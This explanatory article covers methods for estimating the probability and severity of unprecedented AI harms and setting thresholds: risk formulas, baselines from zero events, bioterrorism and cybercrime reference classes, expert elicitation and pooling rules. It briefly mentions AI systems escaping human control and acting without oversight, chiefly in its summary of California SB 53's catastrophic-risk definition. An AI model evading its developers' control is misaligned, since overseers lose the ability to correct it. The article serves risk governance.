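# Estimating the probability and severity of AI harms that have no track record, and using the estimates to set thresholds

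## What is being estimated, and what the numbers are for

Advanced AI models may help people do kinds of damage that have no precedent. The cases that most concern researchers and governments are an epidemic that a small group starts with a model's help, a cyberattack larger than any so far, and AI systems that slip out of human control. No AI-assisted epidemic has happened, so its risk can't be estimated by counting past cases, as an insurer does with house fires. Anyone estimating its probability or death toll has to calculate them from indirect evidence, which includes older attacks of a similar kind, laboratory tests of AI models, and expert judgement.

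The numbers inform decisions that companies and governments have to make anyway. A company with a newly trained model must choose whether to release it, to whom and with what safeguards. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that every such choice accepts some level of risk. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies committed to setting thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable without mitigation. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), from the research group SaferAI, describes more everyday uses. An estimate that covers each step of an attack can show defenders which step to block and researchers which unknown quantity most deserves another experiment. Murray and colleagues also count it as a merit that such an estimate can turn out wrong. If analysts forecast a tenfold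 rise in damage and yearly losses do not change, they have to go back and find the mistake, whereas a forecast of a "significant" rise is much harder to refute.

### Scenarios, probabilities and consequences

The usual starting point is a definition from safety engineering. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, held that a risk analysis answers three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences are if it does happen. One set of answers makes a triplet of scenario, probability and damage. Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, gives an example: a fire or explosion, a likelihood of 0.01%, and $100,000 of damage with two injuries. The risk is the complete list of such triplets, or in symbols

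R = {(s, p, x)}

where s is a scenario, p its probability and x its damage.

Kaplan and Garrick also distinguished risk from hazard, which is a source of danger. The ocean is a hazard to anyone crossing it, but the risk is large in a rowboat and small on the liner *Queen Elizabeth*. A highly capable AI model is also a hazard, and the risk it poses depends on who can use it and what obstacles they face.

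No list of scenarios is complete, as critics of a 1975 American reactor safety study had stressed. Kaplan and Garrick replied by adding an "other" category to the list and giving it a probability like the rest, using the fact that no such scenario has happened yet as evidence. That probability may be small for a mature technology, but it is harder to keep small for AI. Murray and colleagues, for example, concede that their method of choosing scenarios leans towards attacks that resemble past ones, though they think this is tolerable for a forecast of the next 12 months.

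A long list of scenarios is awkward to use, so analysts summarize it, most commonly as *expected harm*, which is the sum of each scenario's probability multiplied by its damage. In an invented example, a firm faces a 10% chance each year of losing $1 million, a 1% chance of losing $100 million and a 0.1% chance of losing $10 billion, and at most one of these losses can happen in a year. The expected harm is $0.1 million plus $1 million plus $10 million, or $11.1 million a year. About 90% of that comes from the $10 billion loss, which would happen on average once in a thousand years.

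Another summary is the probability that harm reaches a given size, found by adding up the probabilities of all scenarios at least that harmful. The same firm has a 0.1% chance of losing at least $10 billion, a 1.1% chance of losing at least $100 million and an 11.1% chance of losing at least $1 million. Kaplan and Garrick call the plot of these points the risk curve, and they insisted that the risk is the curve itself, not its average. They disliked the formula "probability times consequence" because it equates rare disasters with frequent smaller harms. For example, a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of 1,000 deaths has the same expected harm as one certain death every year.

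Analysts still use expected harm despite the objection because it is convenient. It lets them add scenarios together and, as Koessler and colleagues note, express risks as different as hacking and biological weapons in the same unit, so that safety money can go where it does the most good. A careful estimate also gives the chance that harm will exceed some large figure.

### Attempts, success and harm per success

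For harms that people cause on purpose, most quantitative work on AI uses some version of one formula:

yearly harm = number of attempts × probability of success × harm per success

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) applies it to each type of attack separately and then adds up the results. Murray and colleagues further split the number of attempts into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each makes in a year, reasoning that AI can draw new people into crime and speed up those already in it.

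The formula has to be calculated twice, once for a world in which attackers get no useful help from AI and once with AI. The first result is the *baseline risk*. Subtracting it from the second gives the *marginal risk*, the part that AI adds. *Uplift* is the increase in any of the formula's terms that produces this difference. The word is also used more narrowly in "uplift study", which compares how well people do a task with and without AI and gives evidence mainly about the probability of success.

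Suppose a hypothetical type of online fraud has 1,000 attempts a year, 2% of them succeed, and each success causes $1 million in losses. The table shows how total annual losses change when AI raises each of these three numbers separately, and then all three together.

| | Attempts per year | Probability of success | Harm per success | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1,000 | 2% | $1.0 million | $20 million |
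| More attempts | 1,500 | 2% | $1.0 million | $30 million |
| Better odds | 1,000 | 3% | $1.0 million | $30 million |
| Bigger losses | 1,000 | 2% | $1.2 million | $24 million |
| All three | 1,500 | 3% | $1.2 million | $54 million |

The number of attempts rises when a model writes fraudulent messages in bulk, or when people who previously lacked the skill start trying. Each attempt is more likely to succeed when the model helps get past a defence, and each success costs more when the model helps criminals demand more money. Separately, these three changes add $10 million, $10 million and $4 million. Together they add $34 million, which is $10 million more than the sum, because the extra attempts also succeed more often and each success costs more. An analyst who studies only one channel will therefore tend to understate the total, even if they measure that channel perfectly. Better defences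 reduce losses through the same multiplication.

The formula treats its terms as separate, although attackers presumably try more often when they expect to succeed. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they leave this link out. A baseline without AI hardly applies to scenarios where an AI system itself escapes control. Murray and colleagues also don't claim that the formula covers slow, diffuse harms such as disruption of the labour market.

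### Chance and ignorance

Expected annual harm may not resemble the harm in any actual year. Suppose, again with invented figures, that somebody makes a serious attempt to start an epidemic once every ten years, that 1% of attempts succeed and that a success kills a million people. The formula gives 0.1 × 0.01 × 1,000,000, or 1,000 expected deaths a year. The actual number would be zero in 999 years out of 1,000.

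Risk analysts call this uncertainty about chance events *aleatory*. It would remain even if everyone knew the three inputs exactly, just as knowing that a coin is fair does not help to call the next toss. In practice nobody knows the inputs. Uncertainty about whether the success rate is 1% or 0.01% is *epistemic*, meaning that it comes from ignorance and more evidence can reduce it. Kaplan and Garrick used "frequency" for how often something would happen over very many repetitions, and "probability" for a person's state of knowledge. In their example, a man in Los Angeles does not know that there is a rattlesnake in his mailbox. He would call it safe to put his hand in, while anyone who knew about the snake would call it very risky.

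They then combined the two by drawing a probability curve over the possible frequencies. If an analyst thinks it equally likely that a disaster strikes once in 100 years or once in 10,000 years, her probability for next year is the average of the two rates, about 1 in 200. Almost all of that comes from the higher rate. When the plausible rates of a rare event span a wide range, the highest ones mostly determine its probability.

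Most of the uncertainty in AI is ignorance, according to Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*. There is little historical data, outside researchers often cannot examine the models, and even developers cannot fully predict the models' behaviour because they train them instead of designing them part by part. This makes published ranges easy to misread. The ranges that Murray and colleagues collect from experts cover uncertainty about the average value of a quantity, but not its variation from one event to the next. They warn that their totals are probably too low wherever a few enormous events account for much of the harm.

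Three statistical terms come up often. Suppose five experts put the yearly probability of some attack at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 50%. The *median* is the middle answer, 1%, and the *mean* is the sum divided by five, about 11%. A *percentile range* shows how spread out the answers are. The *interquartile range*, for example, runs from the 25th to the 75th percentile and covers the middle half of the answers, here 0.5% to 5%. The same five answers could be reported as 1% or 11%, so to interpret a figure, readers need to know which average it uses.

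### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

Estimates like these become rules when someone sets a *risk threshold*, which is a limit on the probability and severity of harm. Koessler and colleagues give a possible form for AI, in which the likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to cause a stated amount of damage must not rise by more than a stated number of percentage points. Other industries have had such limits for decades. American aviation rules limit the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight hour, which Murray and colleagues convert to one such event in 114,155 aircraft years.

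A *capability threshold* is a level of ability, such as being able to carry out a complex cyberattack from start to finish. When a model reaches it, the developer has to add safeguards. AI companies have mostly chosen thresholds of this kind. Anterola and colleagues cite a count by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which found capability thresholds in 9 of 12 published company safety policies. A threshold's name can be misleading. Koessler and colleagues note that OpenAI used the term "risk thresholds" in 2023 for thresholds it had defined by capability.

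Capability thresholds are attractive because someone can test a model against them before release, but the test result doesn't determine how much harm the model would add. In the fraud example, suppose a test establishes beyond doubt that a model raises the success rate from 2% to 3%. At $1 million per success, the added harm is $10 million a year with 1,000 attempts a year, $1 billion with 100,000 attempts, and close to nothing if only a few vetted firms can use the model. Koessler and colleagues note that the test leaves out how many malicious people there are, how able and willing they are to use the model, and how well prepared society is. Touzet and colleagues describe capability scores as inputs to a risk model, not its output.

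The omission can make thresholds too strict or too lax. Koessler and colleagues worry that companies will set their thresholds too strictly if they ask only whether a capability *could* lead to disaster, not how likely it is to do so. Murray and colleagues point out that a company that tests one capability at a time can also miss a danger that arises only from a combination. But a threshold is of little use if nobody can measure reliably whether a model has crossed it, and harm is far harder to measure than capability. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 report, calls for risk thresholds specific enough that several evaluators with the same resources would reach the same verdict on a model.

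In September 2025 California wrote a harm-based line into law with Senate Bill 53. It applies to "frontier models", which the state defines by the computing power that went into training them, more than 10^26 operations. In the text that AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, a "catastrophic risk" is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on such a model, or its use or release, "will materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to destroying or damaging more than $1 billion worth of property. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

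- gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The single-incident condition makes a large difference, as Anterola and colleagues observe when they compare it with yearly totals. Two thousand frauds of $1 million each add up to $2 billion in a year, but each is far below the threshold. The legislators also excluded information that a model provides if people can find it in much the same form from a source other than such a model. This exclusion is a rough test of marginal risk because it makes a comparison with a world without the model.

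The definition specifies how severe the harm must be, but it gives no number for the probability a risk threshold also needs, and leaves "foreseeable and material" to interpretation. The act requires large developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. California therefore leaves companies to decide which capabilities could lead to the harm and what probability of it is too high.

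## Estimating a baseline when there are few or no past events

Any error in the baseline carries over into the estimate of marginal risk. Baselines are hard to estimate for deliberate epidemics because no terrorist has ever caused one, and for cybercrime because most victims never report it, even though it happens thousands of times a day.

### Fifty years without an event

Suppose a kind of disaster hasn't happened in 50 years of records. Dividing events by years gives a yearly rate of zero, which is a poor estimate because a disaster that happens once in 200 years on average would be absent from a 50-year record about 78% of the time.

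An analyst can instead ask how high the rate could be before 50 empty years became surprising. If the yearly probability is p and the years are independent, the chance of n years without an event is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the usual 95% upper bound:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call the result the *rule of three*. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 50 event-free years, the bound is 3/50, or 6% a year (5.8% without the approximation).

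The 6% is an upper limit, not a best guess, and it falls slowly as the record gets longer. A hundred years without an event bring it down to 3%, and reaching 0.1% would take 3,000. Short records are close to useless. Four years without an event, about as long as AI chatbots have been in wide use, are compatible with a yearly probability as high as 53%.

A best guess needs one more ingredient, which is an opinion about the rate from before the analyst looked at the record. Bayesian statistics makes this opinion explicit as a *prior*, a probability distribution over the possible rates, and then updates it with the data. For the rate of rare events the convenient choice is a gamma distribution, which has two settings, a and b. It works as if the analyst had already watched for b years and seen a events. After n more years with k events, the average of the updated distribution is

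(a + k) / (b + n)

People who want to put in as little opinion as possible often default to the Jeffreys prior, with a = ½ and b = 0. With no events in 50 years, it gives 0.5/50, or 1% a year. The table compares it with three other priors, all updated on the same 50 years.

| Prior | Equivalent earlier experience | Mean yearly rate after 50 empty years | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeffreys | Half an event in no time | 1.0% | 3.8% |
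| Flat (all rates equally likely) | One event in no time | 2.0% | 6.0% |
| Worried analyst | One event in 10 years | 1.7% | 5.0% |
| Sceptical analyst | One event in 1,000 years | 0.1% | 0.3% |

The worried analyst's estimate has fallen from 10% a year to 1.7%, while the sceptic's has hardly moved from 0.1%. If the true rate were 10%, fifty years without an event would happen less than 1% of the time, so the record is strong evidence against rates that high. But it would happen 61% of the time at a rate of 1%, 95% of the time at 0.1%, and 99.5% of the time at 0.01%, so the record does almost nothing to distinguish between these lower rates. When the disagreement is about rates below 1%, the estimate depends almost entirely on the prior.

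Both methods also assume that the rate has been constant for 50 years and will be the same next year. This is doubtful for biological attacks. According to Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, the usual explanation for the absence of epidemic terrorism is that it is technically difficult and, partly for that reason, rarely attempted. If it becomes easier, the lack of events while it was hard is weak evidence about the years ahead. An analyst who therefore counts only the last 20 years gets a bound of about 15% instead of 6%.

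### Reference classes

When there are no past events to count, the other method is to count something more common. A *reference class* is a set of past events that an analyst treats as similar enough to the event in question to use their frequency in the estimate. Righetti, a researcher at the AI governance non-profit GovAI, uses many reference classes as inputs to a model of epidemics started by lone attackers.

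The closest reference class is past biological terrorism, which has few cases. Righetti cites the historian Seth Carus, who counted 14 cases in the twentieth century in which terrorists took an interest in biological weapons. In eight of them, the terrorists acquired one. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, spent an estimated $60 million in today's money on weapons of mass destruction, failed with its biological agents and turned to a chemical one. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States, but anthrax doesn't spread from person to person, so the letters could not have started an epidemic. Righetti reports no case of terrorists successfully using an infectious pathogen.

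Analysts can widen the reference class in several directions, and the estimate changes each time. Righetti needs to estimate, among other things, what share of attackers with the skill to make a pathogen would also get past practical obstacles such as the police. Nobody has data on that, so he collected success rates for other hard and illegal projects. His figures for weapons come from Carus and from a database of terrorists' attempts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

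| Reference class | Cases | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated, high-value heists | 23 | 18 | 78% |
| Terrorists interested in biological weapons who acquired one | 14 | 8 | 57% |
| Attempts to obtain any CBRN weapon | 581 | 263 | 45% |
| The same, by individuals only | 82 | 21 | 26% |
| The same, biological agents only | 130 | 26 | 20% |
| The same, individuals seeking biological agents | 48 | 10 | 21% |
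| Plots to kill a US president since the Second World War that at least injured him | 32 | 2 | 6% |

Righetti treats the heists as an upper bound, since the robbers had more resources than a lone terrorist and the cases are probably not representative. He treats the presidential plots as a lower bound because few targets are so well guarded. The weapons databases probably miss many failed attempts, which makes success look more common than it is, but they also include some substances that are monitored more closely than ordinary biology equipment. He estimates that the success rate for novices in general might be around 20%, with a range of 10% to 60%.

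Narrow classes contain few cases, so the rates estimated from them are uncertain. Ten successes out of 48 are statistically compatible with a true rate of about 12% to 34%, and Carus's eight out of 14 with 33% to 79%. An analyst therefore has to choose between a large class of rather different cases and a small class of similar ones.

The same choice arises in estimating how often people would try. Righetti went through past cases asking whether the person would plausibly have pursued an epidemic weapon if they could have. He cites 13 instances of people pursuing biological agents between 1993 and 2024, evidently a much narrower count than the 130 attempts in the table. About half of these people apparently had a science or engineering degree. A colleague's review found about two cases of science graduates who might have switched to epidemic agents. From these he derives roughly two attempts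 in 30 years, or 0.01 a year for every million science graduates. He also compares epidemic terrorism with mass shootings, suicides by airline pilots and attacks on presidents, judging in each case whether it is rarer or more common. The rates in such comparisons can differ greatly. For example, Americans commit 50 to 80 homicides a year per million people, several thousand times the rate he derives for epidemic attacks.

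Widening the class adds less information than it seems to. If all 13 instances were attempts to cause an epidemic, which is a generous assumption, and none succeeded, the 95% upper bound on the chance of success per attempt is about 21%. Thirteen attempts in 32 years is 0.41 a year, so the bound on the annual chance of an epidemic is about 8%. The rule of three applied directly to 32 years without an epidemic gives 9%. The number of attempts cancels out, so counting them improves the estimate only if the analyst has other information about how often attempts would succeed.

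Laboratory accidents are a different kind of related event. Righetti lists the 1979 anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk in the Soviet Union, a suspected escape of foot-and-mouth disease in Britain in 2007 and, as a possibility, the "Russian flu" of 1977. Accidents can show what happens once a pathogen is loose, but not how many people want to release one. They also don't provide an agreed number. Righetti notes that two scientists, Ron Fouchier and Lynn Klotz, reached vastly different conclusions about laboratory accidents in 2015 despite using similar models.

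The underlying disagreement is about why no terrorist has caused an epidemic. One explanation is that hardly anyone wants to. Most terrorists don't try to kill as many people as possible, and a contagious disease could kill their own side. Al Qaeda and ISIS directed their scientists to weapons that don't spread. The other explanation is that a few people would have tried if they had been able to, and experts gave Aum Shinrikyo and Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", as examples. Both explanations fit the past equally well, but AI help with the technical work would matter little under the first and a great deal under the second.

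### Cybercrime losses

Anterola and colleagues applied the same expected-harm formula to biological and cyber risks. They found the biological evidence too thin to support a numerical threshold, but thought the calculation workable for cyber, mainly because cyber losses already exist and researchers can try to add them up.

Most people start from the total losses that victims report to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). In 2024, victims reported $16.6 billion in losses across 859,532 complaints. Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026) reports that the total rose 26% to $20.877 billion in 2025, with fraud making up 85% of it. IC3 counted 1,008,597 complaints that year, with an average loss of $20,699.

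These are complaints to one agency, most of them from Americans. At the other extreme, Cybersecurity Ventures' *Cybercrime Statistics Worldwide* (2026) repeats the company's prediction of $10.5 trillion for 2025. That figure includes stolen intellectual property and damaged reputations, and the company reached it by compounding growth from $3 trillion in 2015. A baseline this uncertain is nearly useless, because the same percentage uplift could mean $2 billion or $1 trillion in losses.

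Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026) surveyed 27 estimates of the global damage from cybercrime in *Global Cybercrime Damages*, then made their own estimate of about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The total includes money that criminals take, the cost of responding to incidents and spending on defence, for both hacking and online fraud. They left out stolen intellectual property, lost reputation and harm to national security because the available measurements are so poor.

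The first part, about $200 billion, is what businesses and public bodies lose and spend on repairs. It comes from a British government survey of 2,180 businesses, 43% of which had suffered a breach or attack in the past year. Of those, 16% had suffered a bad outcome, and their worst incident cost £8,260 on average. Multiplying these figures gives about $726 per business. The researchers tripled this to allow for other incidents in the same year and multiplied it by the 1.4 million British businesses. They then multiplied by 1.8 to add the public sector and by 32 to scale from the British economy to the world's. The result is close to $180 billion, which they round up.

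Lukosiute and colleagues say the tripling is a guess. Counting only each business's worst incident would give about $60 billion. Businesses that had any breach had about 20 on average, and treating every breach as equally bad as the worst would give $1.2 trillion. The researchers prefer a number near the low end because the worst incident probably accounts for much of a year's damage.

Individuals lose about another $200 billion. A 2020 survey of about 10,000 American adults asked about six kinds of online crime and found an average loss of $49 per adult per year. The researchers adjusted this for inflation, scaled it up to cover the kinds of crime the survey left out, and extended it to the world in proportion to economic output. They inconsistently list the six crimes' share of all cybercrime against individuals as 14% in 2024 but use 30%, the share from the original survey, in their calculation.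 With 14%, the individual losses would be about $440 billion and the grand total about $740 billion, which is still inside their interval.

The last $100 billion is spending on cyber defence. Market research firms put yearly cybersecurity spending at between $155 billion and $244 billion. Lukosiute and colleagues took $200 billion as the midpoint and included only half of it, assuming that the other half pays for clean-up they had already counted.

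Scaling up the FBI's number gives a rough check. The world economy is 3.8 times the size of the American one, and a former head of IC3 said that only 10% to 12% of victims complained. If 10% of losses were reported, the $16.6 billion for 2024 comes to about $630 billion worldwide. If 90% were reported, it comes to $70 billion. The 2025 figure gives $790 billion and $88 billion. The true number is probably below the top of these ranges, because people who lose a lot are more likely to report it, although the FBI's data omits most of the cost of response and defence.

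So the $500 billion figure is accurate to within a factor of a few, and Anterola and colleagues use it only as an order-of-magnitude anchor. That uncertainty carries over to estimates of AI's effect. A 20% rise in cybercrime would add $100 billion a year using the central figure, but $20 billion using the bottom of the interval and $200 billion using the top. Lukosiute and colleagues doubt that such a rise would be detectable in the totals. Reported American losses grew by more than 20% between 2024 and 2025, with 17% more complaints and a 7% larger average loss, and we can't tell from the totals alone whether crime, reporting habits or AI caused the increase.

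A baseline without AI is also getting harder to observe. The Consumer Federation of America estimated that AI-enabled fraud cost Americans $6.3 billion in 2025, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). Recent loss figures therefore already include some of the increase that analysts want to measure against them.

The $500 billion baseline covers everyday crime, which consists of very many modest losses, so it is little help with a single enormous attack. Matthew van der Merwe's report on the American power grid, which appears on GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page, describes a catastrophic attack as a blackout for around 100 million people lasting roughly a week. That would be about 10,000 times as disruptive as any cyberattack on a grid so far, so an analyst estimating its probability again has to start from zero events.

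## Collecting and combining expert judgements

When there are no events to count and no reference class fits well, analysts ask experts for estimates. Structured expert elicitation does this with a fixed procedure that specifies who answers, in what order and format, and how an analyst combines the answers. Letting experts talk until they agree is easier, but groups tend to follow whoever speaks first or is most senior, and a single agreed number doesn't show how much the members' estimates differed.

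### Delphi, IDEA and Sheffield

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, developed the *Delphi* method in the 1950s. Experts fill in a questionnaire separately, a facilitator sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and reasons, and the experts then revise their own answers. The rounds continue until the answers stop changing. Dalkey and Helmer's *An Experimental Application of the Delphi Method to the Use of Experts* (1963) describes an early use, in which seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs a Soviet planner would need to cut American arms production by a given amount. The experts don't meet, so nobody has to contradict a superior. But they also can't question each other properly, and their answers may converge only because people with unusual views got tired of defending them.

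The *IDEA protocol* keeps the anonymous estimates and adds a conversation. Its name stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Hemming, in *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation*, lists the steps:

1. The organisers recruit a diverse group of experts.
2. Each expert investigates the problem alone and gives a private first estimate.
3. The organisers combine the estimates and show the experts how theirs compare.
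4. A facilitator leads a discussion.
5. Each expert gives a second anonymous estimate, and the organisers aggregate these.

The experts don't have to agree at the end. They use the discussion to share evidence and check whether they all understood the question the same way.

IDEA also standardizes the questions. For each quantity, the facilitator asks for the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and the expert's confidence, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between the lowest and highest values. Asking for the extremes first discourages experts from starting with a best guess and adding a little on each side.

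Experts give ranges at different confidence levels, so the analyst stretches or shrinks the ranges to a common level. Suppose an expert's best guess is 20, and they are 60% confident that the true value is between 10 and 50. To get a 90% range, the analyst multiplies the distance on each side of the best guess by 90/60, which gives 5 to 65. For tiny probabilities, this can put the lower end below zero. If the expert's range is 0.01% to 1% with a best guess of 0.1%, the lower end becomes −0.035%. The analyst then has to cut the range off at zero or stretch it on a logarithmic scale, which gives about 0.003% to 3%.

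Murray and colleagues chose IDEA for their AI risk models. For each quantity they collect a best guess and a confidence interval.

The *Sheffield method*, developed by statisticians at the University of Sheffield, has experts agree on a single answer. Each expert first describes their own uncertainty, for example by distributing 20 chips over columns for different ranges of values to make a rough histogram. The facilitator shows everyone the resulting curves, and the group discusses why they differ. The experts then agree on one curve to represent what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion. This lets the group give more weight to good arguments than to bad ones, which an averaging formula can't do. But it also brings back some of the group pressure that Delphi removes, so a lot depends on the facilitator.

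### Cooke's classical model

Delphi panels usually count every expert equally. Roger Cooke's *classical model* gives more weight to experts who have shown they can judge uncertainty. Along with the target questions, the experts answer *seed questions*, usually ten or more, whose true answers the analyst knows or will soon know. For each question, experts state a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile, which divide the possible values into four bins. If an expert judges uncertainty perfectly, 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers will fall into the four bins, in that order, over many questions.

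The *calibration score* measures how far the actual shares are from these:

calibration = P( χ² ≥ 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ) )

N is the number of seed questions, sᵢ is the share of true answers that fell in bin i, and pᵢ is the share expected from a perfectly calibrated expert. The sum is zero when sᵢ and pᵢ match in every bin and grows as they diverge. Calibration is roughly the probability, calculated from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.

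An expert could score well by giving enormous ranges, so Cooke added an *information score*, which rewards narrow ones:

information = average over the questions of Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / rᵢ)

The analyst sets a background range that covers every expert's answers, and rᵢ is the fraction of that range in bin i. An expert whose 90% range fills the middle 90% of the background range, with the median in the centre, scores 0. If the expert's 90% range fills only the middle tenth, the score is about 1.8.

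An expert's weight is their calibration multiplied by their information, or zero if their calibration is below a cut-off such as 0.05. The analyst scales the weights so that they add up to 100%, then uses them to average the experts' distributions for the target questions. The table shows three invented experts who answered ten seed questions. Of the true answers inside each expert's 90% range, half were above the expert's median and half were below.

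| Expert | Below the 90% range | Inside it | Above it | Calibration | Information | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 8 | 1 | 0.83 | 1.0 | 85% |
| B | 2 | 6 | 2 | 0.10 | 1.5 | 15% |
| C | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0.002 | 2.0 | 0% |

Expert C gave the narrowest ranges, but six of the ten true answers fell outside them, so C has no influence on the result. With only ten questions, the weights depend heavily on luck. If one of the answers that fell below B's range had fallen just inside it, B's calibration would rise to 0.31 and B's share of the weight to 36%.

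### Pooling formulas

An analyst who wants a single probability from several experts has to choose a formula, and for rare events the choice can change the result more than replacing one of the experts would. The simplest formula is the average of the probabilities:

p = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

Another option is to average the *log-odds*. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. The analyst averages them and converts the result back:

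L = (1/n) × Σ ln( pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ) ), then p = 1 / (1 + e^(−L))

For small probabilities, the geometric mean of the experts' odds is nearly the same as multiplying their n probabilities together and taking the nth root. In a weighted version of either average, each expert's weight replaces 1/n. Many analysts take the median instead.

Suppose five experts put the yearly probability of an attack at 0.01%, 0.03%, 0.1%, 0.5% and 5%.

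| Pooling rule | Result | As "1 in X" |
|---|---|---|
| Average of probabilities | 1.13% | 1 in 89 |
| Average of log-odds | 0.15% | 1 in 660 |
| Median | 0.10% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Average of log-odds, multiplied by 1.5 | 0.006% | 1 in 17,000 |

If the attack would kill 100,000 people, the average of the probabilities implies about 1,130 expected deaths a year and the median implies 100. The last row shows *extremizing*, which means multiplying the average log-odds by a number above one. Forecasting researchers do this because people with only part of the evidence tend to stay too close to 50%, and it often improves forecasts of ordinary events. Here it produces a probability lower than any of the five experts gave.

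The average of probabilities depends mostly on the highest answer. Without the expert who answered 5%, it falls from 1.13% to 0.16%. The average of log-odds is sensitive to extremely low answers. If the most sceptical expert said 1 in 10 trillion instead of 0.01%, it would fall from 0.15% to 0.002%, while the average of probabilities would hardly change. If any expert answers exactly zero, the average of log-odds gives zero whatever the others say.

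In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which experts and superforecasters estimated risks including human extinction. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of the results, found that 13 of 161 forecasts implied an extinction risk of about 1 in 8 trillion or less. Some forecasts, mostly from superforecasters, were exactly zero, and the analysis left those out of its averages.

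The right way to combine the experts' probabilities depends on why they disagree. If each expert is equally likely to be the one who is right, the probability of the attack is the average of their probabilities. This is the same calculation that gave a probability of about 1 in 200 from possible disaster rates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. If instead the experts share the same evidence and each makes a random error, the extreme answers are mostly noise, and the log-odds average or the median is better. For expected harm, the average of probabilities is the safer default, as long as the analyst also reports how much of the result comes from one expert.

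### What makes judgements more accurate

Cooke's performance weights almost always look good on the seed questions that produced them. A fairer test is to calculate the weights from some of the seed questions and check them on the rest. Colson and Cooke did this for 33 studies in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (2017). With 80% of the questions used to set the weights, performance weighting beat equal weighting in 26 of the 33 studies on a score that multiplies calibration by information. The advantage came from narrower ranges, which made the performance-weighted answers about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones, though their calibration was only about three quarters as good. An earlier test on 14 studies, in Clemen's *Comment on Cooke's Classical Method* (2008), found no statistically significant advantage.

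This is decent evidence for weighting when the goal is a narrow range. It is weaker evidence for catastrophic risks, where a range that is too narrow is usually a worse mistake than one that is too wide. Cooke also helped run the more favourable test, which used his own method's scoring system.

Discussion helps on some questions. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* reports a test in which 76 people, in eight groups, estimated 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef. Judged against the outcomes, the groups' pooled estimates were almost always better than individual estimates. The estimates also improved after discussion, partly because it cleared up ambiguous wording.

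Short training helps too. *Developing expert political judgment* (2016) describes experiments by the Good Judgment Project, a university team in a four-year geopolitical forecasting tournament sponsored by American intelligence agencies. Less than an hour of training in probabilistic reasoning improved forecasters' Brier scores by 6% to 11%. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The questions had ordinary probabilities and were resolved within months, so the results are weak evidence about whether training helps people distinguish 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100,000.

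Participants in FRI's tournament debated extinction risk for four months and could win money for persuasive arguments. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither the specialists nor the superforecasters materially changed the other side's views. Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, said in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that the AI experts' median probability of extinction caused by AI by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap in percentage points halved, but the experts' figure was still about eight times as high. Karger didn't attribute the whole change to the debate, because AI was also in the news at the time.

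The format may be partly to blame, because participants wrote to each other on an online platform and nobody guided pairs who disagreed towards the source of their disagreement. One participant, commenting under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, recalled that feedback often took more than a week, by which time they had forgotten most of their own reasoning. The choice of participants also matters, and discussion can't correct for it. Karger said that three superforecasters declined to join because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks and didn't expect to enjoy forecasting them. He also suspected that some of the most worried experts were too busy working on the risks to take part.

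### Tiny probabilities and the format of the answer

When people estimate a range for an uncertain quantity, it is usually too narrow. Soll, Palley and colleagues report that earlier research on subjective probability distributions found this overconfidence to be pervasive. The error is especially serious for rare, severe events, because the outcomes that an overconfident expert leaves out may account for most of the expected harm.

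*Coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events* reports that people tend to overestimate the probability of rare events when asked for it, yet give those events too little weight in decisions they make repeatedly. In a field study, just after a suicide bombing, people thought the risk of another was lower but behaved more cautiously. An expert's stated probability may therefore be a poor guide even to what that expert believes.

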